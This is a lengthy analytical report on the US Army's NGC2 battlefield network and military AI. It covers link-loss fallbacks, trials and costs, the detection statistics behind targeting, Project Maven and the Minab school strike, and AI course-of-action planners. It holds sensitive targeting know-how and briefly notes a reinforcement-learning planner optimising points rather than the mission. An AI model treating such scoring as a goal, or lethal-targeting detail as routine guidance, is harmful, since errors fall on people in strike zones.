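Losing a radio link can give software more freedom than anyone chose to give it. If software sends a drone unless an officer stops it, and the officer loses contact, the officer can no longer stop it, so level 4 on the scale of delegation becomes level 5 in practice. The two-minute countdown should therefore start only after the officer's screen confirms that it has displayed the order, and the countdown should stop if the connection drops.

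Designers have to make such a choice for every function before the jamming starts. For a brigade that loses contact with division, these would be reasonable defaults:

| Function | Where it normally runs | When the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising vehicles in video | Drone or nearby vehicle | Continues, and stores detections with their original times |
| Common operating picture | A copy at each headquarters | Continues with local reports, and shows the age of everything else |
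| Summarising reports | Rear headquarters or data centre | A small local model covers local reports and names the missing units, or staff read them |
| Forecasting ammunition demand | Division | Uses the last known stocks for a set time, then hands over to the supply officer |
| Proposing courses of action | Data centre | Staff plan by hand from the commander's last stated intent |
| Sending a drone after a countdown | Brigade | Waits for approval from an officer who still has a connection |
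| Passing on requests for fire | Brigade and gun units | Goes to a local commander who already has authority to fire, or expires |

In the last row, a gun unit may have a target and permission to fire but no recent positions for friendly troops. It should not treat their absence from the map as proof that nobody is there.

NGC2's trials included a first test of some of these fallbacks. Jackson (2026), in *4ID Forges the Future of War*, quotes a cavalry squadron commander whose unit lost its connection to the division's cloud under simulated jamming. The squadron could still track the battle and carry out its tasks, and once the connection returned, data flowed "seamlessly" in both directions between the squadron and the division. In another test, the Army cut off a group of rocket launchers from their headquarters and ordered them to carry out a fire mission with the data they had. A manager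 at Anduril, the company leading the 4th Infantry Division's prototype, told The Washington Times that the launchers successfully shared data with each other.

These results are encouraging, but they come from people with a stake in the system. Neither account gives the length of the break, the amount of data each side had changed, or whether any changes conflicted. That last detail matters because a merge is easy when the two sides have worked on different things.

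### From one gun to a division

The Army ran two series of trials to test NGC2 in different conditions. The 4th Infantry Division in Colorado tested all four layers in a series called Ivy Sting. In the Lightning Surge series, the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii tested a second software prototype on radios and other equipment from an earlier upgrade called C2 Fix.

Ivy Sting had been a yearly artillery exercise, but the division ran five in ten months and added something each time. In the first, in September 2025, it found a target and sent the data to a gun, which fired two days earlier than planned, Ellis told Breaking Defense (2025). Ivy Sting 2, in November, used several guns and added tank recognition as part of a plan to grow from a battalion to a whole division (Breaking Defense, 2025). The division also split its command posts into smaller groups and spread them out, according to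 the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control*, a transcript of a briefing during that trial. The fourth trial brought in the Marines and allies, and by the fifth the division was using NGC2 for 35 mission threads, which are tasks followed from start to finish.

Lockheed Martin led the 25th Infantry Division's team of suppliers and delivered the first version of its prototype at Lightning Surge 1 in January (Lockheed Martin, 2026). In the second trial, a month later, fire missions went digitally from observer to gun. A sergeant major told Bailey that this removed human error because soldiers no longer typed in the data. It does remove typing errors, but an observer's wrong grid reference now reaches the gun faster, and fewer people have a chance to question it. Lightning Surge 3, in May, connected sensors, artillery and airspace management across Hawaii, the mainland United States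 and the Philippines.

The Army's testers were more cautious than the commanders. GAO quotes their report on an Ivy Sting trial in January and February 2026, in which they found the transport layer resilient and effective but "not stressed to the fullest capacity". They still planned to examine how the data layer and the cloud worked together over jammed and intermittent links. This matters a great deal for machine learning because a model that works on a full connection may receive only half its data on a bad one. Ivy Mass, a division-wide exercise in May, included cyber and electromagnetic attacks. In its announcement, carried by DVIDS, the Army says the exercise stressed every part of NGC2 but gives no figures for how well the parts performed.

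### Ten days in the Mojave Desert

The largest trial was Project Convergence Capstone 6, a ten-day exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026) reports about 10,000 soldiers, while Ellis later gave a figure of about 8,900 people. Participants tried more than 90 technologies in a mock battle against an opposing force. In *Soldiers employ NGC2 during Project Convergence Capstone 6* (Lee, 2026), an officer of the division explains that one aim was to find out how fast data moved across the network and whether that helped commanders.

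The shared map was the clearest success. Ellis told Axios that what "really worked" was seeing where his soldiers were and where they believed the enemy to be (*Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert*). Soldiers in the field told DefenseScoop that they found live tracking of their own side useful, along with some of the AI applications.

Ellis also said that the division took less than four minutes to process a target and that one command post leader saw a 60% increase in the volume of fires. Ellis credits the increase to better targeting and use of data but acknowledges that the leader did not know the cause. AFCEA's report of the speech omits which earlier exercise the 60% refers to and how many of the extra shots hit anything. A larger division, a longer target list or more guns could also raise the volume. The four-minute figure is a more useful benchmark,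 but without the old system's time in the same exercise, it does not show how much time NGC2 saved.

The complaints were mostly about the lower layers. Hardware overheated in the desert, and soldiers cooled antennas by draping them with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Connections dropped fairly often, and some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the platform. Others told DefenseScoop that certain applications did not show all the data they needed. The cause of that last fault could lie outside the application, in a missing translator, an access rule or a dead radio, and engineers need logs from every layer to find it.

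Some soldiers kept backup maps on whiteboards because, Axios reports, they were still learning to use their tablets. The whiteboards are therefore weak evidence of a fault in the software. An army that relies on tablets should probably keep practising with whiteboards as a precaution. An earlier version of the tablet software made troops in moving vehicles type long passwords while wearing combat gloves. Commanders had suppliers change it so that soldiers only had to log in once.

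The Army announced at the end of the exercise that NGC2 was "ready to scale". Ellis called it "functional but not optimized" in the same U.S. Army statement, and elsewhere "ready, but not done". These assessments are compatible if scaling means delivering the parts that worked. Gen. Christopher LaNeve, then acting chief of staff, said the Army would walk away from equipment that did not perform as advertised, though officials did not name any. Welch told DefenseScoop that it was simpler to deliver data and applications to higher headquarters than to deliver radios and small computers to units further down. Higher headquarters have more power and shelter and better links, so success there is weak evidence that a platoon's equipment will survive the heat.

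### What the base costs

For fiscal 2026, which ended in September, the Army asked for about $3.3 billion for NGC2. GAO added up the request by layer from the budget papers:

| Layer | Request (million dollars) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 215 | 6.5% |
| Data | 140 | 4.2% |
| Infrastructure | 1,211 | 36.6% |
| Transport | 1,742 | 52.7% |
| Total | 3,308 | 100% |

Computers and communications account for about 89% of the money, partly because the Army is replacing old network equipment across many units over 30 months, and every unit needs its own radios, while software costs little to copy. The data layer takes only about 4%, although every application depends on it. An army with a smaller budget cannot save much by leaving out the AI.

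Equipping the 4th Infantry Division with all four layers costs over $1 billion, including hardware, software and licences. The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. At $1 billion each, the divisions alone would cost $11 billion, though officials expect an armoured division to cost more than an airborne one. This rough estimate excludes the corps headquarters, repairs, and replacing computers that may be out of date before the last division is equipped.

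The schedule looks tight as well. Officials told GAO that they based their yearly cost figures on fielding two units a year, each a division or a corps. At that rate, the Army would field 12 units from fiscal year 2027 through 2032. The 4th Infantry Division would bring the total to 13 out of 15, so the Army would have to speed up or count partly equipped units. GAO itself found that the Army could not judge whether the 2032 goal was realistic, because it had no schedule showing which units would receive the system each year after 2027. The Army also had no estimate of NGC2's lifetime cost. Army officials said they wanted to learn from the two prototype divisions before making one. The Defense Department accepted GAO's recommendations to produce both the schedule and the cost estimate.

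In the final version of the fiscal 2026 defence act, Congress had already withheld half of NGC2's funding until the Army explained its plans for buying, testing, integrating and fielding the system, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding*.

The Washington Times reports a fiscal 2027 request of $3.78 billion across several budget lines. Munoz, in *Pentagon budget 2027*, gives $3.7 billion but includes the programme to replace the older network. Ceder (2026), in *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*, gives $904 million for research, development and scaling, which is probably one part of the larger total.

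The Army has begun fielding NGC2 to two corps, each receiving the layers in a different order. III Armored Corps in Texas is getting the transport and infrastructure layers first, including portable satellite antennas and servers that process data in the field, and will get the data and application layers later, Lawrence reports. Until then it will have better radios and computers but no NGC2 data layer to supply a machine learning model with data. I Corps is starting with the software and is due to get all four layers. In October 2026 the Army awarded nine companies $93.6 million for one year's work on applications, according to Ceder. I Corps wants the system in use throughout the corps by the end of fiscal 2027, but its commander, Lt. Gen. Matt McFarlane, said on 13 October that the pace depended on resources he did not control. As of 21 October, the Senate had not passed the annual defence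 bill.

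## Recognising vehicles and other objects in sensor data

An army with working radios and a data layer collects far more images than its staff can look at. In 2022, an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The Pentagon founded Maven in 2017 to handle the same problem in drone video. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) credits Maven's success partly to its narrow aim of finding objects in video rather than automating image analysis as a whole. Pierson used to head analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles mapping and satellite imagery for the US military.

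### From labelled images to a mark on the map

A detector is a neural network that finds the objects in an image and gives each one a box, a class such as "tank", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Many fast detectors belong to the YOLO family, short for "You Only Look Once". Older versions drew several overlapping boxes around one vehicle and then deleted all but the best, which could also delete the box around a second tank parked close to the first. *YOLO26* (2025) describes a version that omits this step.

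To train a detector, people first draw boxes around objects in images by hand. A single Maven algorithm might need 10,000 labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*. Pierson adds that negative examples, images of things that are not targets, often matter as much as positive ones. A network trained without images of combine harvesters may well label one a tank. Fine distinctions take more work. An analyst often needs to know only that an object is a tank, but Pierson points out that targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90, and the enemy keeps modifying both.

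Suppose a drone films the river bank. Its video becomes part of the common operating picture in six steps:

1. The detector draws boxes in each frame and scores them.
2. A filter discards every box that scores below the threshold.
3. A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame, so that ten seconds of video at 25 frames a second shows one truck and not 250.
4. Another program calculates the truck's position on the ground from the drone's position, the camera's angle and the height of the terrain.
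5. The data layer compares the result with reports from other sensors. It then puts an unconfirmed symbol on the map, or holds it back if the army's rules require confirmation first.
6. A person looks at the image and confirms the symbol, deletes it or makes a target nomination.

Heininger reports that in the 4th Infantry Division's trials, the models also nominated targets, and the commander reviewed the nominations before deciding whether to fire. The same detector can use a low threshold for sending a drone to take another look and a high one for drafting a nomination.

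A mistake in the fourth step can put a correctly detected vehicle in the wrong place on the map. If a drone is 1,000 metres up and its camera points 45 degrees below the horizon, a one-degree error in the camera angle shifts the truck's plotted position by about 35 metres. At 10 degrees below the horizon, the same error shifts it by about 600 metres.

### Precision, recall and calibration

Precision is the share of a detector's alerts that are right. Recall is the share of the real vehicles that it finds.

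$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of true alerts, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of missed vehicles.

Testers also need a rule for when a box is in the right place. They usually divide the area that the detector's box shares with the hand-drawn one by the total area the two boxes cover, and accept a result of at least a half. Suppliers often quote mAP50, a measure in Ultralytics' developer guide *YOLO Performance Metrics*. It uses this rule and averages precision over different levels of recall and over all classes. mAP50 is useful for comparing two networks on the same images, but an army will run its detector at one confidence threshold, and mAP50 doesn't give the number of false alarms at that threshold.

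A detector's score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the vehicle is real only if the detector is calibrated, so that about 90 out of every 100 detections with this score are correct. Neural networks are often overconfident, and perhaps only 70 of those detections are correct. Engineers can correct the scores by fitting a simple formula to labelled images that were not used in training.

The correction to the scores holds only where vehicles are about as common as in the images used to make the correction. Suppose half of those images contained a vehicle, so that a corrected score of 0.9 meant odds of nine to one. Over a stretch of river where only 20 in 10,000 image tiles contain a vehicle, the same score means odds of 9 × 20/9,980, or a chance of less than 2%. Software that shows scores to officers should therefore adjust them for how common vehicles are in the area being searched.

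### Twenty vehicles in 10,000 tiles

Take those 10,000 tiles and a detector slightly weaker than the one in the opening section. It finds 90% of the vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of the empty tiles, so it returns 18 true alerts and about 100 false ones. Its precision is

$$\frac{18}{18+0.01\times 9{,}980}\approx 15\%.$$

Precision is low here because the base rate, the share of tiles that hold a vehicle, is low. If 2,000 of the tiles held vehicles, the same detector would return 1,800 true alerts and 80 false ones, a precision of 96%. Any detector will therefore show higher precision in a demonstration on a range full of tanks than in an area where vehicles are rare.

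Even if only 15% of its alerts are correct, the detector saves a lot of work. An analyst who spends 30 seconds on each alert finishes in an hour, whereas looking at every tile for five seconds would take 14 hours. The detector misses two vehicles, but a tired analyst would probably miss some too. The same alerts would be unacceptable as target nominations, because more than four in five would be wrong.

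The army could raise the threshold or add a second sensor, such as a thermal camera. In the table below, the higher threshold lowers recall to 70% and false alarms to 0.1% of empty tiles. The thermal camera responds to 90% of vehicles and 5% of empty tiles, and its errors are unrelated to the first sensor's.

| Setting | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | Vehicles missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
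| Detector alone | 18 | 100 | 15% | 2 |
| Higher threshold | 14 | 10 | 58% | 6 |
| Both sensors must respond | 16 | 5 | 76% | 4 |
| Either sensor is enough | 20 | 594 | 3% | 0 |

Requiring an alert from both sensors gives the best precision, but someone has to get a thermal image of each of the 118 flagged tiles, which may take a second drone and another flight. Accepting an alert from either sensor finds nearly every vehicle but leaves the analyst with five hours of checking.

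Combining sensors is less reliable when their errors are related. Kott and Stump (2019), of the Army Research Laboratory, argue in *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield* that one type of data can help resolve ambiguities in another. But an inflatable tank with a heater inside could fool both an ordinary camera and a thermal one. Two sensors help most when they measure things that are hard to fake at the same time, such as a vehicle's shape and its radio emissions.

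### Snow, wrecks and decoys

These figures also hold only if the river looks like the training images. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven's algorithms struggled in Ukraine with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Developers can deal with snow by adding winter images. The wrecks are harder because somebody must first decide whether a tank without a turret should still be labelled a "tank", when analysts counting enemy losses want it marked but officers looking for targets do not.

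A change of terrain can make the same vehicles harder to recognise. Kott and Stump contrast ImageNet, a research collection with one main object per image, with field data full of partly hidden objects. Training images from open desert may include few vehicles with only the rear showing between trees. Nets and branches also break up a vehicle's outline. Civilian lorries and farm machines cause false alarms when the local types are missing from the training data, and an enemy builds decoys to match the features that a detector or a person relies on.

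Once a detector is in use, the first sign of distribution shift is often that reviewers reject more alerts than they did the month before. Rejected alerts don't reveal missed vehicles, because nobody reviews the tiles that the detector didn't flag. To find them, the headquarters has to compare detections with scouts' reports and have someone check a sample of the unflagged tiles.

Statistical tests can give an earlier warning. Ultralytics' *Optimize computer vision solutions with smart model maintenance* suggests the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers are likely to come from the same distribution. Engineers could use it to compare the brightness of this week's images with that of the training images, and it would probably detect the first snowfall. However, the test detects changes in the data, not a loss of accuracy, so a convincing decoy might not affect the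 result at all.

Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, then director of NGA, explained in GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis* that the agency keeps many Maven models and tailors them to different situations. For Ukraine, the Maven team narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen. Keeping many models means somebody has to switch to the winter one when it snows, and the software should record the change. Pierson reports that newer general-purpose vision models need fewer labelled images, but complains that US approval procedures freeze a model while the enemy keeps adapting.

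### Reporting uncertainty

A network trained to recognise three types of tank may classify a fourth type as one of them with a high confidence score. *U.S. Army AI Research Strengthens Certainty in Battlefield Decision-Making* (Defense Advancement, 2021) describes a project on this problem by the Army Research Laboratory and its university partners. They classified the sources of uncertainty in military networks and developed a way of working towards a mission's goals when the input data are uncertain. They aimed to train neural networks to report high confidence only when their answers are correct. The article gives no error rates, so it does not show how well the method worked.

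One common technique is to train several networks separately and compare their outputs. Suppose five networks give an object scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The average is 0.6, but the scores vary widely, which suggests the object is unlike those in the training data. If all five return 0.6, the image is probably ambiguous, and a closer photograph may make the object easier to identify. Using five networks takes about five times as much computing as using one, which is a serious drawback on a drone, and networks trained on the same summer images can all be wrong about images with snow.

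Software can also return a set of labels, such as "T-72 or T-90", instead of a single label. Engineers make the sets just large enough to contain the right answer in, say, 90% of test cases. A blurred image produces a larger set, so an officer can see that the type is in doubt. The 90% figure no longer holds if conditions differ from those in the test. A third option is to withhold the label and pass the image to an analyst when the image differs too much from the training data.

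Object recognition helps little if officers don't know what to do with the results. Pierson finds little doctrine on confidence scores and uncertainty, and says that organisations without it fall back on manual review. An army could start by writing down which scores justify another drone flight, which justify nominating a target, and what to do when the networks disagree.

### Delta's recognition tools

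Ukraine's Avengers software analyses drone video inside Delta. In September 2024 the country's defence ministry said that Avengers was identifying up to 12,000 enemy targets a week, according to NV's *Ukraine uses AI tools to identify Russian equipment* (2024). The system now processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time, according to the ministry's release *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, which the defence publisher Janes dates to 10 August 2026. The same release puts the system's training data at 5 million labelled battlefield frames, covering tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and aerial targets such as Shahed drones.

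The 70% is a recall figure, and the ministry does not give the precision. Recall alone does not show how many false alarms a detector raises, since one that flagged everything would have a recall of 100%. The release also does not explain how the ministry counts "all" targets. If it counts only those that people found in the same video, the calculation leaves out any target they missed, such as a gun under a net.

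Digital State, a Ukrainian government site, had already published a figure of 70%, but only for vehicles and equipment, with detection in as little as two seconds. Recall may have stayed level as the ministry added infantry, which are smaller and harder to spot, or the ministry may have repeated an old number.

If the average stream lasts half an hour, watching 100,000 streams would take about 310 people working 160 hours each for a month. Even a detector with many false alarms could save much of that time.

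The ministry now lets approved Ukrainian companies train their own models on the collection, and partner countries can join. One use is a drone that enters an assigned area, finds a target by itself and acts on its mission instructions. If such a drone misidentifies an object, it can attack without anyone having reviewed a symbol on a map.

### Maven in exercises and war

Maven's first models went to Somalia in 2017, where special operations troops found them useless and disconnected them. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, reports that the troops later found, with a contractor's help, that the models could sometimes be useful. During one raid, an algorithm detected a person in the bushes whom every human observer had missed. More than half of the detections were still wrong. That figure is old, but it illustrates how a detector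 of rare targets can be wrong most of the time and still find something important.

In a 2020 exercise, a program scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed it, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). After Russia's invasion in 2022, the US 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to help find possible targets for Ukraine. The corps sent Ukraine 70 possible targets on some days and 267 on the busiest, Kraus reports.

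The Maven Smart System is the program's main user software. According to CSIS, US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. The system marks detections from live video with yellow boxes. A user can select one, compare the available weapons by time, distance and fuel, and order the strike in the same software.

The published figures mostly measure speed and volume. CSIS recounts that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000 staff. This is impressive, although an exercise strains a staff less than a war does, and much else about military computing had changed in twenty years. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. In the same article, the Pentagon's chief AI officer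 said that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in the war with Iran, which is about 340 a day. The officer did not say how many of the targets were mistakes, but an error rate of 1% would mean 130 wrong strikes.

NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says that improved Maven models "meet or exceed" human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects. It gives no figures, test conditions or description of the people in the comparison. NGA has set up an accreditation scheme with formal criteria and a standard information sheet for each model. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reported in 2025 that NGA had accredited two models, one of them from Maven.

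### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). US officials told The New York Times that an investigation had found the United States responsible (Klare, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026), but by 23 October the Pentagon had not published them.

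Most public information therefore comes from unnamed officials, who disagree about the software's part in the strike. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people who relied on outdated information. Satellite images had shown new walls and a separate entrance at the school. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unseen because the military's systems were not connected.

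Bloomberg's investigation gives AI a larger role. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, cites Bloomberg's finding that Pentagon investigators listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. EconoTimes, also citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven had recommended the site. These accounts can all be true, because software can recommend a building from an old record and people can approve it without checking the record.

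The records gave the building's location correctly but were wrong about its use, and nothing in these reports suggests that a detector misread an image. Higher precision or recall in finding vehicles would therefore not have saved the school. Pierson counts change detection, in which software compares a new image with an older one, among the proven uses of computer vision. It might have flagged the new walls, but somebody would have had to act on the alert. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), CNN's sources say that the targeting software warned users to recheck old intelligence and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency".

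*U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) reports that Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures since the strike and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. These checks also need thresholds for raising an alarm, because if the software flags every new shed, staff will soon start to dismiss its alarms, including any about a school.

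## Generating and comparing plans

Once an officer has confirmed the four vehicles by the river, the division's staff must decide what to do about them. Software can propose courses of action, but the task scoring limited it to recommending them because few records of past plans exist to train or test it on.

In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave their planning software a template that lists four tests for a course of action. A plan is feasible if the force can carry it out with the time, space and resources it has. It is suitable if it would accomplish the mission, and acceptable if the advantage justifies the losses and risk. It is distinguishable if it differs significantly from the other candidates. A computer can check much of a plan's feasibility by arithmetic, but a commander has to judge whether it is acceptable, because that means weighing lives against an objective such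 as a river bank.

### Three ways to produce a plan

The oldest method describes the mission as a set of choices and searches through the combinations. Suppose the division must get ten companies across the river, using any of four bridges at any of three times. Each company has 12 options, so there are $12^{10}$, or about 62 billion, possible plans. A search program can skip almost all of them. If one bridge cannot carry tanks, the program drops every plan that sends a tank company over it. If a partial plan takes longer than the best complete plan found so far, the program abandons it, because adding companies cannot shorten it.

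The program can account only for what is in its model of the mission, and an enemy's reactions are hard to model. The ten best plans also tend to be nearly identical, differing, for example, only in which of two companies crosses a bridge first. They are too similar to count as distinguishable unless engineers require each new plan to differ in something important, such as the main crossing point.

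Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program repeatedly plays a mission in a simulator. It starts with more or less random orders, receives points for the results, and adjusts its weights to make the orders that earned points more likely. It can learn to deal with an enemy who shoots back, but it needs a great deal of practice. One such program, which Goecks and Waytowich used for comparison, had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) add in *IFPV* that the trained program is often tied to its training environment and may do badly when the weapons or deployments change. If they do change, a staff that has just received its mission has no time to retrain the program.

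The program also optimizes for points rather than the mission. In that comparison, it gained 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and 10 for each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each of its own units destroyed or driven back over a bridge. Trading one friendly unit for one enemy unit therefore leaves the score unchanged. The published scoring list includes no points for seizing the objective.

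A large language model needs no training for a particular mission. Developers give it the order, some doctrine and a list of the forces, and ask for a plan. An officer can then change the plan by typing a sentence. However, the model is weak at numbers and geometry. Huang and colleagues warn that language models may produce plans that contain conflicting actions or impossible movements, or that require more ammunition than the force has. A model that can call a route planner or a fuel calculator should make fewer such mistakes, if it calls them at the right moments.

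### COA-GPT, an early language-model planner

Goecks and Waytowich, of the Army Research Laboratory, built COA-GPT on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and presented it at a NATO symposium in April 2024. It works in six steps:

1. The developers write standing instructions. These describe the model's role as a commander's assistant, require an order for every friendly unit, and allow only two kinds of order: move to a point and fight whatever is on the way, or attack a named enemy unit.
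2. They add doctrine, in this case one short paragraph that names six forms of manoeuvre, four offensive tasks and three defensive ones.
3. The staff supplies the mission, the terrain and a list of all units on both sides with their types and coordinates. One version also accepts a map image.
4. The model returns a named plan with a brief explanation and one order for each unit, in a format that other software can read.
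5. The software draws the plan as arrows on a map. An officer asks for changes in plain language, and the model writes a new version.
6. Once the officer approves, the software runs the plan several times in a simulator and reports the score and the losses.

COA-GPT drafts a plan in seconds and produces a final version in a few minutes with an officer's comments. The researchers tested its plans in a simulator, a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. In the test scenario, 16 friendly units had to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. For each version of COA-GPT, the researchers generated five plans and ran each ten times.

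Without any human comments, the text-only version scored higher on average than the reinforcement learning programs. The best version came within 3.4% of a human expert's average score, but it lost more of its own units than the other methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because each unit followed its first order until the battle ended, while the expert and the learning programs could give new orders throughout.

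This is a good result for a first attempt, but the test was easy. The model received the exact position of every enemy unit, which no staff ever has. The enemy followed a script, holding fixed positions at the crossings while one aviation unit flew a fixed patrol. The game is mostly deterministic, so 50 runs of five plans provide little more information than five runs would. The human comments were two standard instructions that the researchers had written in advance. The expert played the game with a mouse and keyboard, so nobody compared COA-GPT's plans with plans written by a staff.

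### Splitting the work into stages

Two years later, *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposed a system with much more structure. The design, by researchers at South Korea's defence ministry, its defence research agency and Inha University, gives each stage of planning its own software so that staff can see where a recommendation came from.

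In the first stage, a language model reads the order from higher headquarters and extracts the tasks, purpose and constraints. Meanwhile, other programs keep a picture of the enemy up to date. They start with a template of how a unit is arranged under enemy doctrine, for example with command posts on high ground and artillery behind hills, and fit it to the real terrain. As sightings arrive, a model estimates where the unseen units are. The map shows observed units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines. The second stage produces several friendly plans. The third plays each plan against the most likely enemy plan, and the fourth compares their chances of success and expected losses.

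The dashed lines are a good idea, provided that the later stages keep the distinction. A route planner that treats an estimated gun as a real one may send a battalion on a long detour to avoid a gun that isn't there. Testing only against the most likely enemy plan is also risky, since the enemy has good reason to choose another. Park and colleagues illustrate their design with a battalion attack on a hill and a road, but leave testing in simulation to future work. They also think that current AI can generate "all possible" options in such a case, although the ten companies in the example above already had 62 billion options.

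Park and colleagues want mission analysis, the first stage, to be the most precise because errors there spoil every plan that follows. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, October 2026) measures how well current language models do this analysis. It contains ten fictional crises, each with a packet of ten to twelve staff documents. Experts listed 1,257 things that a good analysis should contain or avoid. Twenty models each wrote analyses of up to 3,000 words, and another language model marked them. On a sample of items, its marks agreed with the majority of four trained planners 78% of the time, though the planners often disagreed among themselves.

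The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Across the main group of models, the pass rate was 58% for points stated in one document, 49% for points that required combining several facts, and 33% for judgements not stated in any document. The models were good at listing constraints but poor at anticipating which decisions the commander would face and what information those decisions would need. Asking for more reasoning made no consistent difference.

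Six in ten failures were omissions. In one case the packet named seven partner governments, but Claude Opus 5's analysis mentioned only "willing regional partners". An officer reading that phrase would find nothing wrong with it. Mistakes were rarer, but each analysis still contained three to five of the mistakes on the experts' list, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. The provider's content filter also cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's analyses in mid-sentence, all in two of the ten crises. An army should check for such filters before it needs a model to help produce a plan.

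No human staff wrote analyses for comparison, so it is unclear whether 62% is better or worse than tired staff at a division headquarters would achieve. The benchmark also follows US joint planning, which involves several services, rather than the Army's own procedure.

### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has directly compared planning software with people. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments, teams of developers spend two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. Six company teams and one Air Force team took part in DASH-2 in summer 2025. The task was to choose the best available weapon for an already identified target.

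Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team behind the experiments, gave the best-known figures in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). People produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while software produced ten in about eight seconds, making it about 400 times faster per plan. But Claude said not all of the software's plans would have worked. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports his example of a weapon with an infrared sensor chosen for a target under cloud. Such a mistake is easy to miss because the weapon and target are both real and the target is within the weapon's range.

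The official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more favorable. Henley writes that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance" and that it produced 30 times more options than people did. Two suppliers each generated over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. The general's figures of ten and three give a ratio of only about three, so the figures in the two accounts must measure different things. The accounts may not conflict on quality, because software that makes mistakes can be on par with people who make just as many. Henley also reports that one change to one algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

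In September 2025, DASH-3 set broader problems for American, Canadian and British personnel and for software tools from seven teams. They had to plan an airstrike, move aircraft away from a damaged base, investigate a strange radio signal and protect a drifting ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48% of which were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's courses of action were viable and valid.

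The Air Force itself judged which plans were viable, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. Neither account reports how many plans the judges marked or whether they knew which ones came from software. The comparison is also between the best software and typical people. If seven equally good tools each produced valid plans 80% of the time, and judges marked 30 plans from each, the luckiest tool would typically score about 90%. Luck cannot explain the gap between 97% and 48%, but an army buying software needs to know how the other six tools did.

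Col. John Ohlund, who directs the team, described the other caveats to Breaking Defense. Participants had an hour, under pressure, to solve problems that were deliberately outside their normal training. People forgot material from the roughly 20 pages of briefing papers everyone received, whereas the software retained it. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company with the best tool had cleaned up all the data beforehand, down to the individual spreadsheets. People also had to enter the weather by hand because the simulation could not fully represent it.

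So the 48% probably understates what an experienced crew would achieve on a familiar task. But in war people face unfamiliar problems under pressure, and there the software does seem to have an advantage. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for use, and that generating courses of action was one of 13 steps towards a plan that units could carry out. A lieutenant who took part called some of the software's plans "about 80% solutions", useful as a starting point.

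In a July 2026 experiment, teams spent two weeks building tools to recommend actions against targets and quickly generate courses of action, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*.

### From aircraft to brigades

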